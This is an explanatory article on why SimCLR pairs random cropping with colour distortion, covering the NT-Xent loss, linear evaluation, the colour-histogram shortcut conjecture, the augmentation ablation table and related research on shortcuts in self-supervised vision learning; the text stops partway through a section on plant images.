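# Why SimCLR combines random cropping with colour distortion: the colour-histogram shortcut

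## How SimCLR trains a network and how its features are scored

SimCLR is a method for training a neural network on images without human labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google Research introduced it in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Ordinary supervised training teaches a network to predict a label, such as the name of the object in a photograph. SimCLR instead makes two randomly altered copies of every photograph and adjusts the network until copies of the same photograph give similar outputs and copies of different photographs give dissimilar ones. The hope is that the network learns features that reflect the contents of the pictures, and that those features can be used for other tasks, such as naming objects, with little extra training.

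SimCLR relies mainly on two augmentations, or random alterations of an image. Random cropping cuts out a random rectangle and resizes it to a fixed size. Colour distortion randomly shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and occasionally converts the picture to greyscale. Chen and colleagues found that either one alone gives poor features, while the two together do much better than any other pair they tried. They conjectured that crops of one photograph tend to have similar colour histograms (the share of pixels in each range of colour or intensity), so a network can match crops by colour and learn little else.

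### One training step

Each training step uses a batch of N images. The program applies two randomly chosen augmentations separately to each image, which gives two augmented copies, called views. The batch therefore yields 2N views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and the other 2(N − 1) views, which all come from other images, are that pair's negatives. Because the procedure uses no labels, even two photographs of beagles in the same batch count as negatives of each other.

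Each view then goes through the encoder, the network that SimCLR is meant to train. Chen and colleagues mostly use ResNet-50, a standard image network, which outputs a list of 2,048 numbers called the representation, h. A much smaller network with one hidden layer, the projection head, turns h into a list of 128 numbers called the projection, z. The loss acts on z. After training, the user discards the projection head and keeps the encoder and h. Classifying images from h is more than ten percentage points more accurate than from z. Chen and colleagues guess that this is because the loss makes z lose information, such as colour, that h can keep.

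The program next compares the projections by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that, without the division by length, scaling up all the outputs would make the comparison arbitrarily sharp even though the relationships between the images stayed the same.

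Finally, the loss combines all these similarities into a single number, which is low when positive pairs are much more similar than negative pairs. The optimiser then adjusts each weight in the encoder and the projection head slightly to lower that number, and training moves on to a new batch.

### The NT-Xent loss

A loss that pulls positive pairs together and pushes negatives apart is a contrastive loss. SimCLR's version belongs to a family called InfoNCE, and Chen and colleagues named it NT-Xent, for "normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy". For a view i whose positive partner is j, it is

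$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here z_i and z_j are the projections of the two views, sim is cosine similarity, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every term positive. The sum in the denominator runs over all 2N views in the batch, but 𝟙 equals 1 when k differs from i and 0 otherwise, which excludes the comparison of view i with itself. That leaves one term for the positive and 2N − 2 for the negatives. The temperature τ is a positive constant that the researcher sets in advance. The loss for the batch is the average of ℓ over all 2N views, so each positive pair counts twice, once with each view as i.

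The formula works like a multiple-choice question. Given view i, which of the other 2N − 1 views comes from the same image? The fraction is the probability of the right answer, computed from the network's similarities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

The smallest case has two images, and hence four views. With a temperature of 0.5, consider a view that has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with each of the two negatives. The positive contributes exp(0.9/0.5), about 6.05, and each negative contributes exp(0.1/0.5), about 1.22. The probability of the right answer is 6.05 / (6.05 + 1.22 + 1.22), about 0.71, and the loss is −log 0.71, about 0.34. If training lowers the negative similarities to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.11. If the positive similarity instead falls to 0.5, with the negatives still at 0.1, the loss rises to 0.64. If all three similarities are equal,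 each candidate has probability 1/3 and the loss is log 3, about 1.10.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator gives an equivalent form:

$$\ell_{i,j} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{\text{negatives } k} \exp\big(-(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j) - \mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k))/\tau\big)\Big)$$

In this form the loss depends only on the gaps between the positive's similarity and those of the negatives, so any property that widens the gaps lowers the loss. Suppose the two images are a red bus in a street and a sheep in a green field. An encoder whose output reflects only the average colour of a view might give a similarity of 0.9 for the positive and 0.1 for each negative, and so might an encoder whose output reflects the shapes of buses and sheep. Both would get a loss of 0.34, so the loss does not favour the encoder that responds to shape.

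The temperature τ sets how much weight the closest negatives carry. At τ = 0.5, a negative with similarity 0.8 adds about four times as much to the sum as one with similarity 0.1. At τ = 0.1, it adds about 1,100 times as much. A low temperature concentrates training on the negatives that the network is most likely to confuse with the positive, which Chen and colleagues call hard negatives.

The negatives also prevent constant collapse, in which the network gives the same output for every image. Every positive pair would then agree perfectly, but all candidates would be equally likely, so the loss would stay at log(2N − 1), which is 1.10 in the example above and about 9.01 for a batch of 4,096 images. To avoid collapse, the outputs only need to differ between images, and they can differ in a property that is useless for anything else.

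Wang and Isola made the same point more generally by proving that, as the number of negatives grows without limit, the loss splits into two parts. One is smallest when the two views in each pair have identical outputs (alignment), and the other is smallest when the outputs spread evenly over the surface of a sphere (uniformity). A constant output is perfect on alignment and as bad as possible on uniformity. Networks can also end up between a constant output and an even spread. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* that contrastive training can confine the outputs to a few of the available dimensions, even with negatives.

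### Linear evaluation and the default setting

The loss measures only how well a network matches views, so Chen and colleagues use linear evaluation to test whether its features are useful for other tasks. They freeze the encoder's weights, train a linear classifier on h with the labels that SimCLR did not use, and report the classifier's accuracy on held-out test images. The data set is ImageNet, whose training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual metric is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's first guess is correct. Random guessing would score about 0.1%.

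The classifier is deliberately limited to multiplying each of the 2,048 numbers in h by a weight and adding up the results, once for each class, so a high score means that the encoder had already separated the images by class. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy for the quality of the features, and it is tied to ImageNet's list of categories. They compared it with fine-tuning, in which the encoder's weights also keep changing while the network learns from a small labelled set. Across encoders trained for different lengths of time, the two scores rose together almost in a straight line. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still treats scoring with a linear classifier as standard.

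Chen and colleagues used a default setting for their experiments on SimCLR's components, and most of the SimCLR numbers in later sections come from it. They trained a ResNet-50 encoder on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data set, with a batch size of 4,096, which gives each view 8,190 negatives. The default augmentations are random cropping with an occasional left-to-right flip, colour distortion and a slight blur. One run took about an hour and a half on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, so they could repeat it with one component changed at a time.

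Training for 100 epochs is too short for the best results. The default setting scores 64.5%, while the same network reaches 69.3% after 1,000 epochs. A ResNet-50 trained directly on the labels scores 76.3%. At 100 epochs, a batch of 256 scored 57.5% and a batch of 4,096 scored 64.6%, but most of that gap disappeared (62.8% against 64.5%) under a different rule for scaling the size of weight updates with batch size.

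### Matching well and learning well

Matching accuracy and the linear evaluation score can be compared to see whether they move together. Chen and colleagues recorded both while varying the temperature and while leaving out the division by length in the similarity calculation. Matching accuracy here is the share of cases in which the network ranked the true partner first among 4,096 examples.

| Similarity | Temperature | Matching accuracy (%) | Linear evaluation (%) |
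|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.05 | 90.5 | 59.7 |
| Cosine | 0.1 | 87.8 | 64.4 |
| Cosine | 0.5 | 68.2 | 60.7 |
| Cosine | 1 | 59.1 | 58.0 |
| Plain dot product | 10 | 91.7 | 57.2 |
| Plain dot product | 100 | 92.1 | 57.0 |

The network with the highest matching accuracy in the table has the worst features, and one that found the right partner only 59.1% of the time has slightly better features. These runs differ in the loss itself, so they don't establish that accurate matching harms features. But matching accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing among these settings.

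A shortcut is a feature that solves the training task without serving the task's purpose. One known shortcut came from batch normalisation rather than from the photographs. Batch normalisation, a component of networks like ResNet, rescales the signals inside the network by their mean and variance over a group of images. In large training runs, each chip normally computes these statistics for its own share of the batch. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, were training with a similar contrastive loss when they noticed that their network quickly reached a low loss but learned poor features. They suspected that the statistics leaked information about which views belonged together. The problem went away when they shuffled the images among the chips so that the two views of a pair no longer shared statistics. Chen and colleagues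 guarded against the same leak by computing the mean and variance over all chips.

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, constructed a case in which good and useless features can provably have the same contrastive loss. Their inputs are strings of numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends only on the first few positions, and the augmentation shrinks all the others by a random factor. Two encoders have exactly the same loss, 4.939, but one allows perfect classification and the other only 50% accuracy, which is chance level. The bad encoder can exist because shrinking a number does not change its sign, so every view still identifies its original exactly. An encoder can therefore match views without error by giving each original an arbitrary code unrelated to the label. A linear encoder, which cannot represent such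 codes, had a worse loss of 5.134 but an accuracy of 99.5%.

The same authors extended the idea to photographs using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image that survive augmentation and so identify the image. The Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a far lower contrastive loss than a ResNet, but their features were close to useless for classification. The ResNet ignored the added pixels and did well. The outcome therefore depends on the network as well as on the views, and a ResNet that ignores stray pixels won't necessarily ignore a cue as broad as colour.

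In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised model in which a few hidden factors generate each image, and the two views of a pair can differ in some of those factors but never in others. They proved that in this model an encoder that distorts the distances between images can reach a strictly lower loss than any encoder that preserves them. The proof assumes infinitely many negatives and an encoder that can compute any function, so the result does not predict how a particular ResNet will behave.

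When Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR with a single augmentation, the network could pick out the positive pairs almost perfectly, but its features scored poorly under linear evaluation.

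## What two random crops of the same image share

When cropping is the only augmentation, a network can match two views only by what cropping preserves. Cropping moves and enlarges the contents of a photograph and cuts some of them out, but it hardly changes the colours of what remains.

### How SimCLR crops an image

Chen and colleagues took their cropping method from the supervised training of the Inception image classifiers. For each view, the program randomly picks an area between 8% and 100% of the photograph, with every value equally likely, and an aspect ratio (width relative to height) between 3/4 and 4/3. It cuts out a rectangle of that size and shape at a random position, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and, half the time, flips it left to right. The flip makes little difference, as the default setting scores 64.5% with it and 63.4% without it.

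SimCLR resizes both crops to the same dimensions. A crop covering 8% of the photograph's area has sides about 28% as long as the photograph's, so resizing enlarges its contents about 3.5 times as much as those of a crop of the whole photograph. A dog that fills one view may occupy a corner of the other. If one crop lies inside the other, the network has to match a part to a whole, and if they lie side by side, it has to match two neighbouring parts. Earlier methods set these two tasks with specially designed networks, and Chen and colleagues point out that random cropping sets both without any change to the network.

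Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, distinguish random resized cropping from a plainer crop, which cuts fixed-size windows out of an image already resized to 256 by 256 pixels, so the zoom never varies. The two kinds of crop are hard to tell apart by eye, but Moutakanni and colleagues note that features learned without labels became markedly better at classifying images in 2018, in two systems whose code used random resizing.

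The two crops often share much of the photograph. If crop areas are uniformly distributed, the average crop covers 54% of the photograph. In about 58% of pairs, the two areas add up to more than the whole photograph, so the crops must overlap. Both crops cover less than a quarter of the photograph in only about 3% of pairs. Even crops that don't overlap come from the same camera at the same moment, so they tend to have the same lighting, a similar palette and similar textures, such as grass or brick.

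Two crops of the same image usually show the same object too. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, sampled a million pairs of crops from ImageNet and classified each crop with a trained ResNet-50. About 15% of the pairs seemed to show different things, such as a mug and some food, or a hedgehog and the grass around it. The figure is rough because the classifier's mistakes count as mismatches. Crops of a hedgehog and of grass may well differ in colour too, and Chen and colleagues claim only that "most patches" from an image have a similar colour distribution.

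Cropping changes a photograph's colour histogram mainly by changing which parts of the photograph are visible. The histogram doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so moving or flipping the contents leaves it unchanged. It records the share of pixels of each colour rather than the number, so enlarging the contents barely alters it. Small crops of the side of a red bus and the sky above it would have very different histograms, but two large crops of the same street would have similar ones.

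### The published histograms

Chen and colleagues supported their conjecture with one figure, which shows histograms of pixel intensities for several crops of each of two photographs, all on identical axes. Each histogram pools the red, green and blue values. Without colour distortion, crops of the same photograph have similar histograms, which differ from those of the other photograph. They conclude that "color histograms alone suffice to distinguish images".

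Pooling the channels removes most of the information about hue. A pure red pixel and a pure blue pixel each have one value at the maximum and two at zero, so an entirely red image and an entirely blue one would give the same plot. The figure mainly shows how many values are dark and how many are bright. Keeping the channels separate could only add information, so the figure probably understates how well colour identifies an image.

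However, the figure shows only that histograms can distinguish two photographs, whereas a network in the default setting has to find a crop's partner among thousands of candidates. Chen and colleagues also computed the histograms directly from the pixels, without a network, so the figure shows that the cue is available but not that a trained encoder relies on it. They write only that neural nets "may exploit this shortcut".

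*The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports that features from contrastive training rely more on colour, and contain less information about shape, than features from supervised training. This fits the conjecture but doesn't show that cropping is the cause, because contrastive and supervised training also differ in their losses and usually in their augmentations.

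### Matching by histogram in a toy case

Suppose a program matches crops by colour. It sorts the pixels of each crop into five hue bins and records the share in each bin. Image A is mostly red and image B is mostly yellow.

| Crop | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first crop | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, second crop | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

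The program searches for the partner of the second crop of A using cosine similarity, the same measure that SimCLR applies to its projections. The dot product of the two A crops is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49. Their lengths are 0.735 and 0.678, so their similarity is 0.49 / (0.735 × 0.678), or 0.98. The similarity between the second crop of A and the crop of B is 0.26 / (0.678 × 0.648), or 0.59. The program therefore picks the first crop of A, which is the right partner, without any information about what either picture shows.

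The margin is modest because shares are never negative, so any two histograms with a bin in common have a positive similarity. Subtracting the average share, 0.2, from every bin removes much of this common part. The similarity between the two A crops stays at 0.98, but their similarity with B drops to 0.25. If a second crop of B had the same histogram as the first, the loss at a temperature of 0.5 would be 0.65 for the raw histograms and 0.38 after the subtraction, compared with 1.10 for guessing.

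A convolutional network could easily compute something similar without detecting edges or recognising shapes. Each filter gives a response at every position in the image, and ResNet-50 averages its final responses over all positions to produce h. If a filter responds to red wherever it occurs, its average response is roughly the share of red in the view. A few such filters give a coarse histogram, and a projection head can do the subtraction.

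### How much information the matching task requires

In the default setting, each view has 8,191 candidates for its partner. Picking one of 8,191 equally likely options takes log₂ 8,191, or about 13 bits. A network that gives every image the same output has a loss of about 9.01, which is the same quantity in natural logarithms. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so the published figure of two photographs demonstrates only one of the 13 bits.

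A histogram can in principle hold that much. If each share is a multiple of 0.1, there are 1,001 possible histograms with five bins, which is about 10 bits, and 92,378 with ten bins, which is about 16.5 bits. Both are upper limits, because photographs are not spread evenly over the possible histograms. Many have blue sky above something green or grey, for example. Two crops of one photograph also differ, as the A crops do by 0.1 in two of the bins, so fine distinctions between histograms are unreliable.

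A crop's partner ranks first only if all 8,190 negatives are less similar to the crop. If one negative in a thousand had a closer histogram than the partner, about eight would rank ahead of it. A coarse histogram alone would therefore probably not be enough for the near-perfect matching that Chen and colleagues observed with single augmentations. A finer record of colour might be enough, as might a coarse one combined with texture and brightness.

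Recognising the class of the object is not enough to match two crops of the same image. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so in a batch of 4,096 images, about four others share the class of any given image. With two views each, they contribute about eight negatives. An encoder that perfectly recognised only the class of each view would still have to choose among about nine candidates, which takes about three more bits of information. Colour can help supply them, because it often differs between two photographs of the same kind of dog. The matching task therefore rewards a network for using colour even when it already recognises objects.

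### Colour shortcuts before SimCLR

Researchers had been running into colour shortcuts for several years before SimCLR. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network on pairs of neighbouring patches from one photograph to predict in which of eight directions the second patch lay from the first. They hoped this would require the network to recognise objects, since a cat's ear belongs above its face. To stop it from following lines from one patch into the next, they left a gap of about half a patch between them and shifted each patch by up to 7 pixels.

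The network used another cue, chromatic aberration. Many lenses focus colours slightly differently, so one colour channel, often green, is shrunk slightly towards the centre of the picture relative to the others. This leaves faint green and magenta fringes that depend on where in the photograph a patch came from. A network that can detect the fringes can work out the position of each patch separately, and from those positions the direction from one patch to the other. Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when patches that the network treated as similar turned out to come from the same position in different photographs, whatever they showed.

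To check whether a network could use colour fringes to locate patches, Doersch and colleagues trained one to predict the coordinates of single patches. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. That comparison makes the network look better than it should, because the best tenth was chosen after the fact. A fairer comparison is the same experiment with the green–magenta component removed from every pixel, where the error on the best tenth rose to 0.321. The increase is evidence that a trained network used the fringes, and SimCLR's histograms don't provide evidence of this kind. Doersch and colleagues proposed either removing the green–magenta component or replacing two of the three colour channels with noise, and found that the two remedies worked about equally well.

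Other researchers used milder treatments for the same fringes. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) describes training on greyscale images 67% of the time, which improved the features but did not entirely solve the problem. Removing colour altogether made the features worse. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposes blurring only the colour channels, which fades the fringes but keeps brightness details and broad areas of colour. Both groups wanted to keep some colour because it is useful for recognising things.

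Chromatic aberration indicates where in a photograph a patch came from, whereas SimCLR's shortcut would indicate which photograph a crop came from. Doersch and colleagues considered a task much closer to SimCLR's, in which a network would distinguish real images from images with one patch replaced by a patch from elsewhere in the data set. They rejected it as trivial because they thought differences in colour statistics and lighting would be enough to solve it, though they did not test this. For their own task, they took both patches from the same photograph so that colour and lighting would not help. SimCLR with cropping alone trains the network to tell crops of one photograph from crops of others, which is the kind of comparison they expected colour to make easy.

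Bojanowski and Joulin (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning by Predicting Noise*, faced the problem in a method that, like SimCLR, learns to tell images apart. They assigned each training image to a random point on a sphere and trained the network to map the image, after random cropping and flipping, to that point. They regularly swapped assignments between images to make the mapping easier. To avoid trivial solutions such as "clustering according to colors", they converted each image to greyscale and applied a Sobel filter, which records how quickly brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel, leaving essentially a picture of edges.

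They report that this filtering greatly helped, but the experiment they describe does not show that their own method would have grouped images by colour. They trained the network AlexNet on ImageNet with labels, and its accuracy fell only from 59.7% to 57.4% when it saw edges instead of colour photographs. So a classifier can get most of the information it needs from edges.

*Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (2019) comes closer to showing it. The method alternates between grouping images by their features and training the network to predict the groups. After training on ordinary colour photographs, the researchers measured how much colour varied within each of 3,000 randomly chosen groups. These groups were more uniform in colour than groups made from the features of RotNet, a network trained to predict how far an image has been rotated. They explain that grouping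 by colour satisfies the training objective because it gives groups of similar size that a network can easily predict. They too switched to Sobel-filtered input.

In all these cases, someone had to notice the shortcut before removing it. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) tried to automate this in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. They placed a small second network, called a lens, in front of the main network. The lens alters each image to raise the main network's training loss, and is penalised for every pixel it changes. They reasoned that the features that make a task easiest to solve are also the easiest for an opponent to attack.

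They first tested the lens on a shortcut they had added themselves. In the RotNet task on CIFAR-10, they added to each picture a small arrow that showed the rotation. Classification accuracy from the learned features fell from 81.8% to 17.8%, and the lens brought it back to 76.8%. With artificial colour fringes instead of the arrow, accuracy was 19.3% without the lens and 73.5% with it.

They then applied the lens to Exemplar, an older method similar to SimCLR. Exemplar makes eight altered copies of each image, with random shifts, changes of scale, brightness and saturation, and frequent conversion to greyscale, and trains the network to bring the copies together and push other images away. The lens shifted the colour of the whole image, even though two thirds of the copies were already grey. Minderer and colleagues infer that the network can easily solve the task by matching the average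 or dominant colour of an image. Changing every pixel incurs a large penalty, so the lens would be unlikely to do it unless the network relied heavily on colour. Training with the lens raised accuracy on ImageNet from 43.7% to 46.1%.

Minderer and colleagues also tried the lens on SimCLR, which appeared while they were finishing this work. The lens mainly reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail, much as SimCLR's own colour distortion and blur do. With those augmentations in place, any amount of the lens lowered the linear evaluation score from its baseline of 68.9%. When they removed the colour jitter and blur, the lens improved the features, but not beyond those of SimCLR with its original augmentations.

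## The ablation of single and paired augmentations

Besides the histograms, Chen and colleagues supported their conjecture with an ablation, which removes or swaps parts of a system to find out what each part contributes. They trained SimCLR with seven augmentations, one at a time and in every ordered pair, and scored each network by linear evaluation on ImageNet. Cropping alone reached 33.1% and colour distortion alone 18.8%, but cropping followed by colour distortion reached 56.3%.

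Three of the seven augmentations change where things are or which parts of the picture are visible: random cropping (with resizing and an occasional flip), cutout (blanking out a block of the image), and rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees. The other four change how the picture looks without moving anything: colour distortion, Gaussian noise (adding a random amount to each pixel), Gaussian blur, and the Sobel edge filter.

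### One view altered, the other left alone

ImageNet's photographs vary in size, but all the images in a batch must be the same size. SimCLR therefore usually takes a random crop for each view and resizes it. This makes the other augmentations hard to study on their own, because a test of blur would also be a test of cropping if each view had its own crop.

Chen and colleagues got around this by altering only one of the two views. They took a single random crop of the photograph, resized it to the standard size and copied it. One copy went to the encoder unchanged, and the other first underwent the operation or operations under test. The scores are consistent with both copies coming from the same crop. Blur alone scores 2.6%, but if the copies came from different crops, "blur alone" would amount to cropping plus blur and should score about 35%, as that pair does.

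The design lowers the scores, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Applying cropping and colour distortion to both views gives 63.2% instead of 56.3% for the same length of training. They argue that the design should not substantively change the effect of one augmentation relative to another, which seems right for the most important comparison. Adding colour distortion to cropping raises the score by 23.2 points in their ablation, and by 23.9 points (from 40.3% to 64.2%) in a longer rerun for *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) that altered both views.

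When cropping is being tested, the design also changes what the network has to match. The altered copy is a crop of a crop, so it always shows part of what the other copy shows. In ordinary SimCLR, the two crops can also lie side by side or overlap at the edges.

Placing one crop inside the other probably makes colour a more dependable cue than it is in ordinary SimCLR. If the inner crop covers a share p of the outer one, and a share r of the inner crop's pixels are red, then at least p × r of the outer crop's pixels are red, apart from small effects of resizing. Two crops that lie side by side have no such minimum. With SimCLR's usual range of crop sizes, the inner crop covers 54% of the outer one on average. If an inner crop of that size is 70% red, the outer crop is at least about 38% red.

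### The scores

The table gives each network's linear evaluation accuracy in per cent. The row is the operation applied first, and the column is the one applied second. Where the two are the same, the network trained with that operation alone.

| First \ second | Crop | Cutout | Colour | Sobel | Noise | Blur | Rotate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 33.1 | 33.9 | 56.3 | 46.0 | 39.9 | 35.0 | 30.2 |
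| Cutout | 32.2 | 25.6 | 33.9 | 40.0 | 26.5 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| Colour | 55.8 | 35.5 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 20.8 |
| Sobel | 46.2 | 40.6 | 20.9 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Noise | 38.8 | 25.8 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Blur | 35.1 | 25.2 | 16.6 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Rotate | 30.0 | 22.5 | 20.7 | 4.3 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 2.6 |

The order of the two operations hardly matters. Colour distortion followed by cropping scores 55.8%, half a point less than the reverse. In 12 of the table's 21 pairs of different operations, the two orders score within 0.2 points of each other. Only the two orders of colour distortion and noise differ by more than 1.7 points (11.4% against 7.5%). If each score comes from its own training run, this agreement suggests that chance differences between runs are small. The gap of about ten points between the best pair and the next best is far too large to be due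 to chance.

No augmentation works well alone. Cropping does best, cutout comes next at 25.6%, and blur and rotation score only 2.6% each.

Combining two augmentations does not help in general. Cropping with rotation scores about three points less than cropping alone, and colour distortion with noise scores well below colour distortion alone. Only five of the 21 pairs score more than five points above the better of their two augmentations, whichever is applied first. Four of those five combine an operation that hides part of the picture (cropping or cutout) with one that disturbs its colours (colour distortion or the Sobel filter). The fifth combines cropping with noise.

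### Near-perfect matching with poor features

Networks trained with a single augmentation matched views almost perfectly, though Chen and colleagues give no matching accuracies for them. A network could match views this well because each operation leaves some simple property of the image nearly intact.

With blur alone, both views show the same crop in the same position, but one is slightly softer. A network could match them without recognising edges or objects, by dividing each view into a 4 by 4 grid and recording the average brightness of each cell, which blur barely changes. With ten levels of brightness per cell, the grid can distinguish up to 10¹⁶ images, or about 53 bits. The actual figure is lower because neighbouring cells in a photograph tend to be similar, but finding a view's partner among 8,191 candidates takes only 13 bits.

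Rotation makes this grid useless for matching views, because it moves every cell to a new place. But rotating an image by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels, so its colour histogram stays the same. Colour distortion changes the histogram but leaves every outline in place, so a network trained with colour distortion alone could match views by the positions of their strongest edges.

This would explain why colour distortion alone gives poor features even though it disturbs the histogram. A network has at least two easy cues, the colours and the layout of the picture. Colour distortion disrupts only the colours, and cropping disrupts the layout but preserves most of the colours, so the network can rely on neither cue when the two are combined. The score of only 21.0% for colour distortion with the Sobel filter fits this account, because both operations disturb colour and leave the layout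 unchanged.

This account is inferred from the scores. Chen and colleagues name only the colour cue, and only for cropping. They also observe that combining augmentations makes the matching task harder and the features dramatically better. The table shows that difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Adding rotation to cropping presumably makes matching harder too, because the network has another change to handle, yet the features get worse. Which cue an added operation disrupts seems to matter more than how much harder it makes the task.

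### Reading the table as a test of the conjecture

If crops of one image are easy to match because they share a colour histogram, then adding an operation to cropping should help most when that operation disturbs the histogram. The operations combined with cropping differ greatly in how much they do this. The last column of the table below is an inference from how each operation works, not a measurement from this experiment.

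| Added after cropping | Accuracy (%) | Change from cropping alone | Effect on the colour histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 56.3 | +23.2 | Shifts and reshapes it at random |
| Sobel filter | 46.0 | +12.9 | Replaces colours with edge strengths |
| Noise | 39.9 | +6.8 | Spreads it out, with little change in the average colour |
| Blur | 35.0 | +1.9 | Narrows it slightly |
| Cutout | 33.9 | +0.8 | Removes one block's pixels |
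| Rotation | 30.2 | −2.9 | None |

The order is roughly what the conjecture predicts. The operations that leave the histogram almost unchanged improve little or not at all on cropping alone, while the two that change it most give by far the largest gains. Noise falls in between, but it also obscures fine texture, so its gain may have nothing to do with colour.

The Sobel filter is the most informative comparison, because it has little in common with colour distortion except that both interfere with colour. Bojanowski and Joulin had already used the filter to keep colour out of training, and so had *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data*, both feeding the network only filtered images. SimCLR's ablation applies the filter to one view of each pair, so the encoder must produce similar outputs for an edge image and the full-colour photograph it came from. The photograph's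 colours don't help match it to the edge image, which has no colour.

Chen and colleagues do not discuss the Sobel result as evidence about colour, and it only partly supports their conjecture. Besides colour, the filter removes smooth shading and the overall brightness of each region, which a network could also have used to match crops. The gain of 12.9 points therefore shows that some cue the filter removes was making the features worse, and colour is only the most obvious candidate.

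The ten-point gap between the Sobel filter and colour distortion also has several possible explanations, which the table can't separate. The filter may destroy detail that is useful for recognising objects, so that a network trained to match edge pictures to photographs learns to ignore that detail. The gap may also arise because colour distortion is random, whereas the filter always turns a given crop into the same edge picture. Or it may arise because edge pictures make up half of the encoder's training inputs, while linear evaluation tests it on photographs.

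Removing colour can't be all that matters, because the Sobel filter removes it more thoroughly than colour distortion does, yet performs worse when combined with cropping. With cutout, the filter performs better, reaching 40.0% against 33.9% for colour distortion. One possible reason is that the filter erases the pattern of light and dark regions, which colour distortion mostly preserves. That pattern is a useful cue only when the regions line up between views. They do with cutout, which leaves the rest of the picture in place, but seldom with cropping.

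*Multi-Modal Deep Clustering* (2019), which describes a method for grouping CIFAR-10 images without labels, also suggests that the filter has both a benefit and a cost. The filter improved the groups when the method used no other training task, but made them worse when the network also had to predict how far each image had been rotated. The paper's explanation is that the rotation task already directs the network to the object, and colour then becomes a helpful clue to what the object is.

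Converting images to greyscale is a cleaner test of the role of colour, because it removes hue and saturation but keeps outlines, texture and the brightness of every pixel. SimCLR's colour distortion includes greyscale, but the ablation did not test it separately. In *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2023) trained SimCLR with only cropping and greyscale and reached 63.5% on ImageNet, although they converted images to greyscale with a probability of only 20%. Of the augmentations they added to cropping, including colour jitter, blur and solarisation (inverting the brighter pixels), greyscale had the largest effect on ImageNet accuracy.

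Their 63.5% is not comparable with the 56.3% in the ablation, because they used different code and settings and tuned them carefully. Their result does make it less likely that brightness was the main shortcut, which is one explanation of the Sobel result. A network can still match a grey crop to a colour one by how light or dark they are, so greyscale should then have helped little. The large effect of greyscale points to hue and saturation.

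### How far the results extend

All 49 scores come from ResNet-50s trained for 100 epochs. The choice of network could matter more than the short training, because a ResNet can easily compute a rough histogram, and Saunshi and colleagues found that other networks can use cues that a ResNet ignores.

The scores also come from a single data set, ImageNet. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) points out that ImageNet photographs usually show one object near the centre, so a random crop almost always contains part of that object. This favours cropping, which appears in all of the highest scores in the ablation. In a photograph of a busy street, two crops may show different things. Training on MSCOCO, whose everyday scenes each contain several objects, gave features that were worse at telling objects apart than training on crops centred on single objects from the same collection.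 The paper concludes that aggressive cropping is harmful unless the photographs are centred on objects.

*Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) disputes that conclusion. It reports that momentum contrast, the method of He, Fan and colleagues, works well on both kinds of photograph, and that more aggressive cropping reduces performance on other tasks only slightly. The ablation's finding in favour of cropping may therefore hold beyond ImageNet, but neither result shows whether adding colour distortion helps as much on scenes.

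*Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) provides some evidence about colour from another data set. It ranks six kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-10 by average relative confusion, with random resized cropping first and colour jitter second. However, CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures of single objects, so it resembles ImageNet in the respect that matters here.

Plants are a harder case because colour can help distinguish species. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026) trained SimCLR with a smaller network, ResNet-18, on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 species. They scored its features with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image according to the training images with the most similar features. Random guessing would score about 0.02%.

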